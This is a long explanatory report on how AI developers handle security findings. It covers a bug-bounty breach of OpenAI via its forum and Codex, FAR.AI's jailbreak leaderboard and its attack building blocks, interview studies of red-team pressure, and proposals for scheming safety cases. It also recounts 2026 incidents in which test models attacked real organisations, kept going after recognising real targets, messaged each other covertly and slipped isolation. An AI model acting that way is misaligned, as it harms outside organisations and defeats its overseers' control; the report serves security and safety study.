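OpenAI reacted much faster to a conventional flaw in July 2026. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security firm Hacktron describe it in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They had suspected that OpenAI's public help forum might offer a way into the rest of the company, because users log in to it with their OpenAI accounts.

The forum runs on Discourse, another company's software. Discourse passed one type of uploaded picture to an image-processing library called libheif, and the installed version lacked a security fix, so an attacker could run commands on the forum's server by uploading a specially made picture. From there the researchers used a weakness in OpenAI's login system to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several employees who had signed in to the forum. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's private code.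 To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had an employee's Codex propose a harmless change to that code.

The researchers submitted a report through OpenAI's bounty between 8 and 10 a.m. UTC on Saturday 25 July, added the proof that afternoon, and stopped testing. They also messaged friends at OpenAI. At 10.49 that night, roughly 14 hours after the first submission, the company told them it had fixed the problem. In CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had limited what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. A token is a digital pass that a website issues to someone who has logged in. Limiting its permissions removes part of the cause, because anyone who breaks into the forum again should get a token that gives access to much less.

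Discourse received its own report the same day. It had a fix by Monday and isolated its image processing to limit the damage from similar flaws. On Tuesday it published an advisory that told people who run their own forums how to update. OpenAI has not publicly described its login flaw, according to The Hacker News. An advisory from OpenAI would have been less useful because the company had already changed its servers and customers had nothing to install.

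On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. It added that its bounty excluded tests of the forum and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI had good reason to say so, since it cannot give researchers permission to break into another company's systems. But the researchers found the weakness only by going through the forum, and someone who kept to the rules would have stopped at the login page.

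The finding earned Hacktron a bounty and, later, a partnership with OpenAI. Zhang announced in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the firm would help test OpenAI's systems, with a focus on connections to outside services. In November OpenAI also raised its security bounties. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and an exceptional report could now earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI applied the new rates to awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's award missed that window by about a month.

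The Hacktron report was easy to act on because the attack worked reliably enough to demonstrate, the cause was a particular permission, and OpenAI could not dispute the severity when an outsider's proposal was in its private code. Guan's attack also came with proof and a critical rating, but a lasting fix would have removed abilities that made the tool useful.

Other outside reports to OpenAI fit the same pattern, as far as The Hacker News's short notices show. Zenity Labs found a flaw that let one malicious link create an agent with an employee's access, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June 2026. Check Point found a hidden route through which a prompt could send a user's conversation out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed it in February. Both fixes changed the software around the model. When the security firm Tenable reported seven weaknesses in November 2025, several of them based on prompt injection,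 OpenAI had fixed only some by the time of publication. The finders chose to publicise these cases, so one can infer little from them about how often OpenAI leaves conventional flaws open.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The FAR.AI leaderboard is the nearest thing to an outside audit of how well developers deal with known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code and online forums. Twenty-three were core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to complete a missing chapter of a technical manual. The others modified the attack, for instance by adding a false authority, putting the request into code or asking a follow-up question. The researchers combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

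They tried each attack on up to 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per field and continued only if the attack succeeded on at least half. They then tried 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, before using all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of those 72.

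| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The last two figures are statistical lower bounds. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and an attacker might find a jailbreak after several hundred more tries.

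Language models graded the answers. The researchers compared the grades with human judgments of 600 answers, and the two agreed on 89 per cent. The automatic graders missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of harmless or useless answers, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. Neither the automatic graders nor the human judges checked whether the dangerous instructions would have worked.

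The zeros need more caution because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, including the boundary-point attack, which skilled attackers use against strong safeguards. UK AISI had help that FAR.AI didn't, and broke Sol's cyber safeguards in every round. FAR.AI also does paid or invited work for developers, including OpenAI, but the published method and the size of the gap make favouritism an unlikely explanation.

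The most useful comparison for judging remediation is between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The company may have strengthened only its biological safeguards, or the new model may simply refuse biology questions more readily. Either way, the improvement in biology did not carry over to the other fields. The result can't show what happened to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, because nobody has said whether his method was among the 67.

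The comparison also suggests that quick fixes can help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which other developers already run defences, including separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and its answer. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also withstood the same attacks. But Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so Google is partly right about the time needed. A developer starting from nothing would need that long to catch up, but one with these checks already in place could block a reported class of attack much faster.

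FAR.AI gave the companies the full results before publication, to correct errors and help them improve. It has promised to test new flagship models as they appear. If it runs the same 1,500 attacks on the next Grok and Gemini, comparing the counts will amount to a public retest, which no bounty programme offers. But a developer could train its models on those attacks so that they do well without becoming much safer, so FAR.AI would need to add some new attacks each time.

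### Bounties, legal protection and a clearing house

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and colleagues at many institutions proposed "bias and safety bounties" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Developers would pay outsiders for finding harmful behaviour in AI systems, as software companies already did for security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted part of the idea, but their bounties mostly cover a few severe dangers and often require an NDA. The company also still decides which findings to pay for and which problems to fix.

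*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the process. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for finders, broad disclosure programmes at developers, and a way to send one report to every company the flaw affects. The programmes would include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. That promise would have let Barton-Cooper retest his jailbreak without risking his account. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 comes close to these terms, but only for one model and one kind of harm.

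FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the form and the delivery route. Researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released it in July 2026 as a free tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws, identified the affected companies, helped arrange repairs and then published advisories. With FLARE-AI, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four models could write one report instead of searching four websites. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no developer that has committed to it.

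Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for reports of AI jailbreaks. It would check the identity of the finders, rate each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would pay for the bounties and have a limited period to fix each jailbreak before the finder could publish. Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rating rules, accept reports all year and let an independent expert hear appeals.

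A common rating would help most in disputes like the one over Fable 5, where Anthropic and the government each judged a finding in which they had an interest. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could be a starting point for cyberattacks, but it does not cover weapons. If developers paid for the clearing house, it would need protection from their influence. Its collection of working weapons jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves. The delay before publication is harder to set than for software, because a company may block every known prompt and still be unable to tell when the weakness itself has gone.

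Some developers already share information about such vulnerabilities privately. The Frontier Model Forum arranged this for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How often they use the arrangement is not publicly known, and outsiders can't submit anything to it.

OpenAI appears to prefer simpler terms when it is the one reporting a flaw. When its engineers find flaws in other organisations' software, they prefer to write to the vendor's security address or report privately on GitHub. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, they "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs", though the policy doesn't give NDAs as the reason. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a person who finds a weapons jailbreak of an OpenAI model has no safe channel for reporting it in the same way.

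## What red teamers say about pressure from managers

Outside researchers can complain publicly when a company ignores their reports, unless an NDA forbids it. People who attack AI systems as part of their job seldom do, though Shane Jones did so in signed letters. Two interview studies got some of the others to talk by withholding most of their names. Ren and colleagues spoke to 17 people in China, some of whom said their managers wanted a test to cause less trouble. Singh and colleagues asked mainly about methods, but some interviewees described companies that collected findings without saying what became of them.

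### Who took part in the Chinese study

Ren and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Every participant had direct experience of harmful content made by AI. The researchers turned away two people who tested AI for textile factories, because they looked for faulty cloth rather than harm to users. The researchers also used the first two interviews to improve the questions. The other 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average.

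Five of the 17 people were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who also did red teaming and five were university researchers. Two worked for outsourcing firms, one was a product manager and one was an outside expert on crisis management. The systems they tested included a shopping site, a social network and a therapy chatbot.

To analyse the transcripts, two researchers separately read five to ten of them and labelled what people said with short codes. A remark about a boss who wanted gentler attacks might get the code "pressure to go easy". They settled disagreements by discussion and produced 266 codes in 31 categories. They then sorted these by the source of the influence (the individual, the organisation or the technology) and by the part of the work it affected. They found three patterns, which the paper calls resistance, "mediocracy" (doing the minimum that regulators require)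 and inertia.

This method can reveal kinds of pressure that nobody had thought to ask about, but it can't measure how common they are. Participants may recommend colleagues with similar complaints, and the managers they criticise don't get to give their side. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience. The university researchers may never have argued with a product manager about a launch, and the paper doesn't identify anyone as working at a leading US laboratory. It also reports 17 interviews but gives several results out of 15. The two early interviews may explain the difference, although the table of participants includes both people.

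### Hints to let the defenders win

The paper uses "resistance" to mean a company's refusal to make the changes a serious finding calls for. P7, an outsourced tester, said his boss implied at the start of an exercise that the red team should not be too harsh on the blue team. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that the red team needed to let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

P8, the other outsourced tester, attacked a weather prediction system. His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. The testers also produced entertaining false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might work as publicity on social media. Then the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. P8 explained, "they want the blue team to win". His team switched off the monitoring features that the attacks relied on, which ended the test without repairing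 the flaw. The testers could still force their way into the system behind the AI, and the defenders could not prevent it because the weakness was in the architecture.

The paper does not say whether anyone later redesigned the system. It also identifies the angry people as P8's "leadership" in one place and as his clients in another.

These are the study's two clearest cases of managers interfering with a test, and they may describe the same exercise. Both men worked for outsourcing firms, and both mentioned false weather alerts and red teams of six. Ren and colleagues do not address this possibility. If both men were describing one exercise, most of the evidence for direct interference comes from a single project. Their agreement would make the account of that project more credible, but there would be less evidence about other companies.

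An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up described a milder case. Her team simulated crowds of users sending difficult requests over weak connections, and early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. She described heavy pressure, and a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The conflict was probably normal, since the director wanted a release and the testers had found a reason to wait. At least the company could not avoid the problem by telling the testers to stop, because Apple set the standard.

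### Why late tests lead to narrow fixes

Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after engineers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before public release. When testing happens this late, some findings take much more work to fix than others.

Suppose Ines had looked for weaknesses in the email assistant while it was still a plan. She could have pointed out that it should not be able to send mail while reading a stranger's newsletter, and the designers might have spent a week changing the plan. If she instead reports the problem two weeks before launch, engineers need eight weeks to rewrite permissions, screens and tests, while a filter for her wording takes two days. The manager must choose between launching on time with the filter and launching six weeks late with the redesign. He may choose the filter knowing it is weak, particularly if his own boss judges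 him on the launch date.

A finding about the design is also more likely to embarrass a particular person than a finding about one prompt, because it implies that somebody made a bad decision months earlier. That person may be senior to everyone on the red team. Ren and colleagues therefore want red teaming to start early and continue throughout development, when changes are easier to make and testers are less likely to look like troublemakers.

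Most of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed preferred to test late, after other checks and before release. One practitioner explained that by then the product's purpose and setting are clear. Another said her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. This is reasonable, since attacks on an unfinished product may find faults that would have disappeared anyway. But although the final product is the most realistic target, managers have the fewest practical ways to respond by then.

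A company could review the design early and attack the finished product later. Before a working model exists, reviewers can ask whether an email assistant should send mail unprompted. An audit expert in the American report suggested a further stage after release, to study how the system affects its users.

The cost of training models also limits how developers respond to findings. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that red-team findings might contribute to fine-tuning, a limited round of further training, but would not justify spending millions of dollars to retrain a large model from scratch. A security specialist said the right fix is often to change the software around the model. An engineer who trained models said that people like her understood how to reduce harm, but others further down the line decided how customers used the model. This means a tester can convince someone who understands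 a finding without getting the product changed.

Philip, an academic expert on AI policy, proposed making the next training run the deadline for acting on red-team findings. In his example, OpenAI should not have begun training GPT-5 until it had responded appropriately to what red teamers found in GPT-4. This would make fixing deep faults part of the schedule. But developers could also use it as an excuse to postpone every difficult fix until the next model, while people keep using the current one.

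### Testing for what the regulator checks

In the second pattern, minimum compliance, teams often work from a list of words. One participant checked a social media company's bot, which wrote comments under users' posts. Four people on his team each monitored a different set of keywords, and they discussed nothing else. The crisis expert tested a government chatbot using a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet monitoring firms had compiled. His job was to write prompts that might make the bot repeat one of the terms.

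A keyword test is easy to run and easy to prove to an inspector. But a bot could tell a teenager that nobody would miss her and still pass, as long as it used no word on the list. The test also makes a narrow fix attractive, because blocking the listed words is enough to pass the next time.

A red teamer at an e-commerce company said it put shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single the company out. It would not be the least compliant, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would lose customers because its product would be worse.

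If regulators punish only the worst offender, each company needs to be safer than just one competitor. When that competitor relaxes its standards, the others can relax theirs a little and still avoid attention. A fixed minimum standard would prevent this, though companies might then do only the minimum. Ren and colleagues detected irony in the employee's remark, and one employee cannot speak for a company's whole policy, but the remark is still useful evidence of how she understood her company's incentives.

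Not every company in the study behaved this way. An engineer on the therapy chatbot said that when a test user showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. He saw this as a duty to the people helping to test the product. Two of the university researchers said they reported findings directly to regulators, which the companies in the study largely avoided.

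Singh and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Paras, a practitioner whose company had enrolled him in red teaming, valued a list of known risks because it showed testers where to look, but he had noticed that testers fall back on the list even when encouraged to go beyond it. To avoid gaps in coverage, organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event gave participants 21 categories of harm. Anthropic instead told some paid testers to make its model behave badly and judge for themselves what was harmful. A company that wants to learn about unknown failures needs some testers who work without a list, though their results will probably be harder to compare.

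### Attacks that nobody tries

Inertia here means that a red team reports few problems because of how the company has set up its work. A university researcher said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, so they attack where the defenders expect them to and become less creative. Several participants both attacked models and helped to defend them. One safety researcher planned attacks, ran them and then wrote the suggestions for improvement. This can get problems fixed sooner, but a person who has proposed a fix may be less eager to break it.

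The crisis expert's manager, by contrast, told testers to use their imagination. He reasoned that engineers would already have fixed any working attack that was documented online. Testers who followed this instruction would not retest old fixes, even though a patch may have stopped only the published wording.

Singh and colleagues similarly argue that testers who know too little about a system have trouble finding its weak points, while those who know it too well become complacent. They borrow a phrase about the need to balance "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance". A company could mix insiders, who know where the access controls are, with newcomers, who haven't learned to assume that certain attacks are impossible.

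### Six juniors against seventeen seniors

P7 described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. He said being outnumbered put the testers under social pressure throughout. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Of the 13 participants who gave a size for their red team, ten said it had ten people or fewer.

A small red team can be enough, since an attacker needs only one way in while defenders have to protect everything. The paper also gives too few figures for blue teams to establish a typical ratio. A red teamer's rank probably matters more than the size of the team. An intern who reports that the architecture is unsafe is contradicting people who understand it better, or seem to, and who may influence whether she gets a permanent job. Reporting a single bad answer is likely to be easier for her.

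P7's team made up some of the difference with automation. It used ChatGPT to rewrite false information in many versions and fed them to the system under test. Eventually the red team led the exercises. But 11 of the 15 participants, despite high hopes for automated red teaming, avoided the existing products, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

Low status also affected who did the most unpleasant jobs. The red teamer at the e-commerce company said that men once did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. When some complained about how the work affected their lives, they left or managers moved them to other work. Women, whom managers considered more "stable", gradually took over all of the testing. Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. Treating testers this way harms them and makes it harder to keep experienced people, who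 remember which attacks worked last year and could check whether they still work.

Contractors have a different kind of low status. Singh and colleagues report that companies rarely told contractors what had been done about their findings. David, the audit expert, took part in an exercise where the developer said it might use the testers' prompts to update its safety filters. The content policy also seemed open to change, but he never learned whether the exercise changed either. Some contractors kept a safety problem from the company that hired them so that an NDA would not stop them from discussing it publicly later.

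The two studies agree most clearly that a tester's job often ends with the report, and that other people decide whether it leads to anything. The hints to lose appear only in the Chinese study. This may reflect a real difference between companies or a difference in the questions asked, because only Ren and colleagues set out to study how organisations shape the work. Nearly all of the American interviews took place between August and December 2023, and the report does not name most employers, so some interviewees may have worked at leading laboratories. Practices there could have changed a great deal since.

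Pressure from managers can also help testers. Paras said that fear of a public failure in the first week after launch leads companies to spend heavily on testing beforehand. That fear is strongest for failures that look bad in a screenshot, so it may do little to encourage testing for slow or technical failures. He also said that one alarming example is not enough to change policy, because colleagues push back. Testers first have to find more cases and measure the pattern, and a team called in just before release doesn't have time to do that.

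### Changing what testers and defenders gain

In a survey cited by Ren and colleagues, 98 per cent of leading experts on advanced AI agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should take precautions such as assessing risks before release and engaging external red teams. That agreement does not settle how to get testers to try hard or companies to listen to them. The most specific proposals are in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. It concerns systems that might secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A developer could argue that its controls would stop such a system because a red team had failed to get past them, but that argument does not hold if the red team had an incentive to fail.

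They first suggest paying testers partly by results, with larger rewards for larger flaws, so that a tester gains something from a finding that delays a launch. But suppose a severe flaw earns $20,000 and a minor one $500. A month's search with a 10 per cent chance of finding a severe flaw is worth $2,000 on average, while a month spent retesting old fixes might turn up one minor flaw. A tester who needs the money will therefore neglect the retests. She also has an incentive to exaggerate the severity of the flaws she finds. An engineer who both builds and attacks a system could collect a reward for a flaw he had left in it.

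Paying per attack is no better. Singh and colleagues describe how crowdworkers attacking a model for Anthropic raised their earnings by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, with little thought about whether the attack was useful. A fixed fee for careful retests, with a bonus for serious new flaws, would avoid the worst problems of both systems, as long as someone outside the product team set the ratings.

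A second proposal is that red teamers should hold no stock options in the developer, so that a delayed launch costs them nothing. The rule could leave testers poorer than the engineers whose work they criticise, which would lower their status further and drive good people into other jobs. Paying them the same total in cash would fix this, but managers could still control their promotions. P7 and P8 worked for outsourcing firms and probably had no shares in the products they attacked, yet they felt the strongest pressure in the study.

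Their experience also gives reason to doubt that outside testers would fully solve the problem. A private testing firm wants the next contract, and a developer can choose the firm that gave it the least trouble last time. Balesni and colleagues favour outsiders with better incentives, such as government institutes and expert organisations. Philip suggested paying testers from public and philanthropic funds instead of developers' budgets. This would remove the fear of losing a customer, but testers would still need the developer to give them access, and a charity or government may want certain results too. An academic who took contracts from several companies told Singh and colleagues that she did not depend on the income. She could presumably risk annoying a client, but a system that relied on such people would exclude many others.

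Balesni and colleagues propose paying the defenders, or blue team, more if the red team gives up after fewer rounds. This should encourage the blue team to look for fixes that stop a whole family of attacks, since each narrow patch invites another round. But the blue team could also reduce the number of rounds by lobbying for a weak red team or a short list of permitted attacks, or by blocking so many harmless requests that the product becomes useless. Singh and colleagues cite examples of such cheating collected by the writer Micah Zenko, including organisations taking vulnerable machines offline before a security test. The bonus would therefore also need to account for blocked harmless requests, and the blue team should have no say in who attacks it.

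Another version ties defenders' pay to the number and severity of real incidents for several years after release. This rewards fixes that last, but also rewards a team that doesn't look for incidents or rates them as minor. For rare disasters, it mostly rewards luck. If a careful team's system has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and a careless team's has 2 per cent, their chances of going three years without one are about 97 and 94 per cent, so both teams will almost certainly collect the bonus. The same paper suggests giving defenders stock to align them with the company's long-term interests, which works only if they have to keep it for years. Otherwise they gain from a successful launch, just as the red team would have.

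Balesni and colleagues also consider withholding some details of successful attacks from the blue team, so that it cannot just patch those specific attacks. Withholding too much would leave engineers unable to reproduce the failure. It might be better to give them half of the successful prompts for the repair and keep the other half for the retest.

They call good incentives for red teams an open problem and do not rely on pay alone. They outline a process with a red team, a blue team and a judge. The red team names a safety property it thinks it can violate and proposes an attack. The blue team may object that the attack is unfair, and the judge decides whether the test goes ahead. If the controls fail, the blue team has to change them and be tested again. The red team can also bring new attacks after release, and the judge can pause or restrict the system while the teams investigate.

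To end such a test, P8's managers would have had to persuade the judge that breaking into the weather system was unfair or did not matter. Ordering the attackers to stop would not have been enough. But if the same managers appoint the judge, they can pressure her instead of the attackers. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the process extensively in practice.

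## Security tests that reached real systems: the response of four laboratories

During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Such tests often run with some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. The main protection for outsiders is then the sandbox, a closed set of computers meant to contain the attacks. The developers had to repair their own testing after it failed and affected organisations that had never agreed to take part.

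The break-ins happened during tests run by two companies, the contractor Irregular and OpenAI. In Irregular's tests, models from all four laboratories reached outside systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment* describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company with a reported value of $450 million in 2025. In OpenAI's own test in July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

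### One fault at Irregular

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test computers should have had no connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that the models had been told they were offline, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked that site. Meta described the same coincidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

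After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in six runs (Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of missing all six, so only a nearly complete review was likely to find them all. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

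Google's case became public last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

| Laboratory | When Irregular told it | When it disclosed | Its explanation | What it paused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late July, according to Irregular | 30 July | A misconfiguration by Irregular, after a miscommunication | Suspended its tests on 23 July, reviewed past runs and began contacting victims on 27 July |
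| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment, after a misunderstanding with Irregular | Irregular paused the tests, and OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside testing |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | By 7 August | Irregular wrongly let the model reach the internet | None reported |
| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | An inadvertent break-in during testing | None reported |

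Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest was in April. The fault therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for two or three months at a company whose business is running such tests safely.

### Why one fault led to four announcements

Each laboratory had to find and warn its own victims, which explains some of the delay in publishing. Anthropic began contacting organisations on 27 July and published three days later, while it was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI published six days after Irregular notified it. Google took about seven weeks to publish. It may have had more to investigate, or seen no urgency after warning the three companies Gemini had broken into.

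Irregular was the only party in a position to know about all four cases, but it did not disclose how many there were. *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether other laboratories were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Contractors normally owe their clients confidentiality, so the silence is understandable, but Irregular could have given the number without naming the laboratories.

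No outside body was responsible for compiling the cases. CERT/CC can warn all the affected companies and publish one advisory when a flaw affects many companies' software, but that process does not cover a contractor's badly configured test, which is not a product flaw. Each laboratory also had reason to prefer a short statement about its own model. The first to speak publicly drew most of the attention, and a company that waited could present its case as another example of a problem the public already knew about, though there is no evidence that Google waited for that reason.

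The separate announcements made the problem harder to understand. Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would raise questions about the models' capabilities, whereas one badly configured test environment raises questions about managing a supplier. Irregular has an interest in the second reading. It stressed that the incidents involved no "sandbox escape" and that there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

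Zvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, considers the models' behaviour the more important failure, because a model should notice that it has reached a real target, stop and alert its developer. Anthropic's cases offer some support. One of its models stopped when it realised the target was real. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) recounts that in four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found evidence that the company was real but carried on. Disconnecting the test computers would have prevented all of these break-ins, but it would not have made Opus 4.7 more likely to stop if it reached a real target elsewhere.

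Irregular published a postmortem on 14 August that described what went wrong and the company's repairs but did not give the total number of attacks on real systems. The Blaze reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of "marketing spin" and of wording that made several compromises sound like one. His complaint is also relevant to the repairs, since a customer can't judge whether a fix covers every case without knowing how many there were.

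According to OpenAI, Irregular says that the problems are no longer active and that it has added safeguards to the test environment. Irregular is also writing testing standards. Two simple measures would guard against this fault whatever caused it. Before each run, a small program on the test computers could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if it got an answer. Testers could also give fictional companies web addresses with an ending such as .example, which internet standards reserve so that it never leads to a real company. A laboratory could ask for the results of the outside-contact check after every batch of tests instead of relying on Irregular's assurance.

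### OpenAI's first repair

The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI, which had a chance to stop it before any outsider was involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, an internal team noticed in late May that agents which should have been working separately were leaving each other messages, and that some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next incident did not recognise the significance of this. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the report, is harsher, saying that people saw the activity and decided neither to halt the work nor to tell more senior staff.

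On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability. According to its timeline, the team finished the rebuild on 8 July and the agents reached the internet again the same day. By 11 July the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

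This was the kind of quick patch that Ines's email company might have made, and it failed within a day. The team fixed the outage and the weakness it had been shown. Colleagues elsewhere in the company knew that agents had been looking for ways out for weeks, but the team did not, so it had no reason to ask whether they would look for another way out. To retest the fix, the team would have had to watch what the agents did in the rebuilt environment before restarting the full set of tests.

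Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on the 20th, and the company announced its involvement on the 21st. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face spoke up.

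### Three pauses

OpenAI began its first pause immediately after the discovery, stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a second pause, in which the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments and tested them with attacks. The largest planned training run was still on hold when it was published. OpenAI gave two reasons for the delay, the July incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks,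 so the delay can't be attributed to that incident alone.

In the same post, OpenAI announced new rules requiring stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code and automated monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches. Committing that much computing to every run makes the announcement more credible.

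On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, as Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule called for a stop about two hours earlier. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took more than a week, but the process for acting on an alert still didn't work.

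In August OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised component would not by itself open a way to the internet. A month later the error, a single wrong setting, was enough to allow limited internet access. OpenAI was still introducing those controls, which may explain why one error was enough.

OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers, decided not to resume training that model and paused all frontier training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear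 power use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous.

### Attacking the rebuilt environment

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the rebuilt system. Frontier models now train in an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages where they can practise searching and browsing without accessing live sites.

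OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack this environment. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the post, says the attacks ran in separate copies of the research infrastructure, under extra monitoring. The experiments used hundreds of billions of tokens. In some, the agents assumed that an inner layer of protection had already failed. The agents had the source code, the settings and notes on possible weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had given government testers similar help.

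The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including the software that separates one virtual computer from another, and wrong settings in services that OpenAI runs itself. After July the company had cut most outside connections but kept a few for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's admission that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". Agents that should have been isolated from one another also found hidden ways to communicate.

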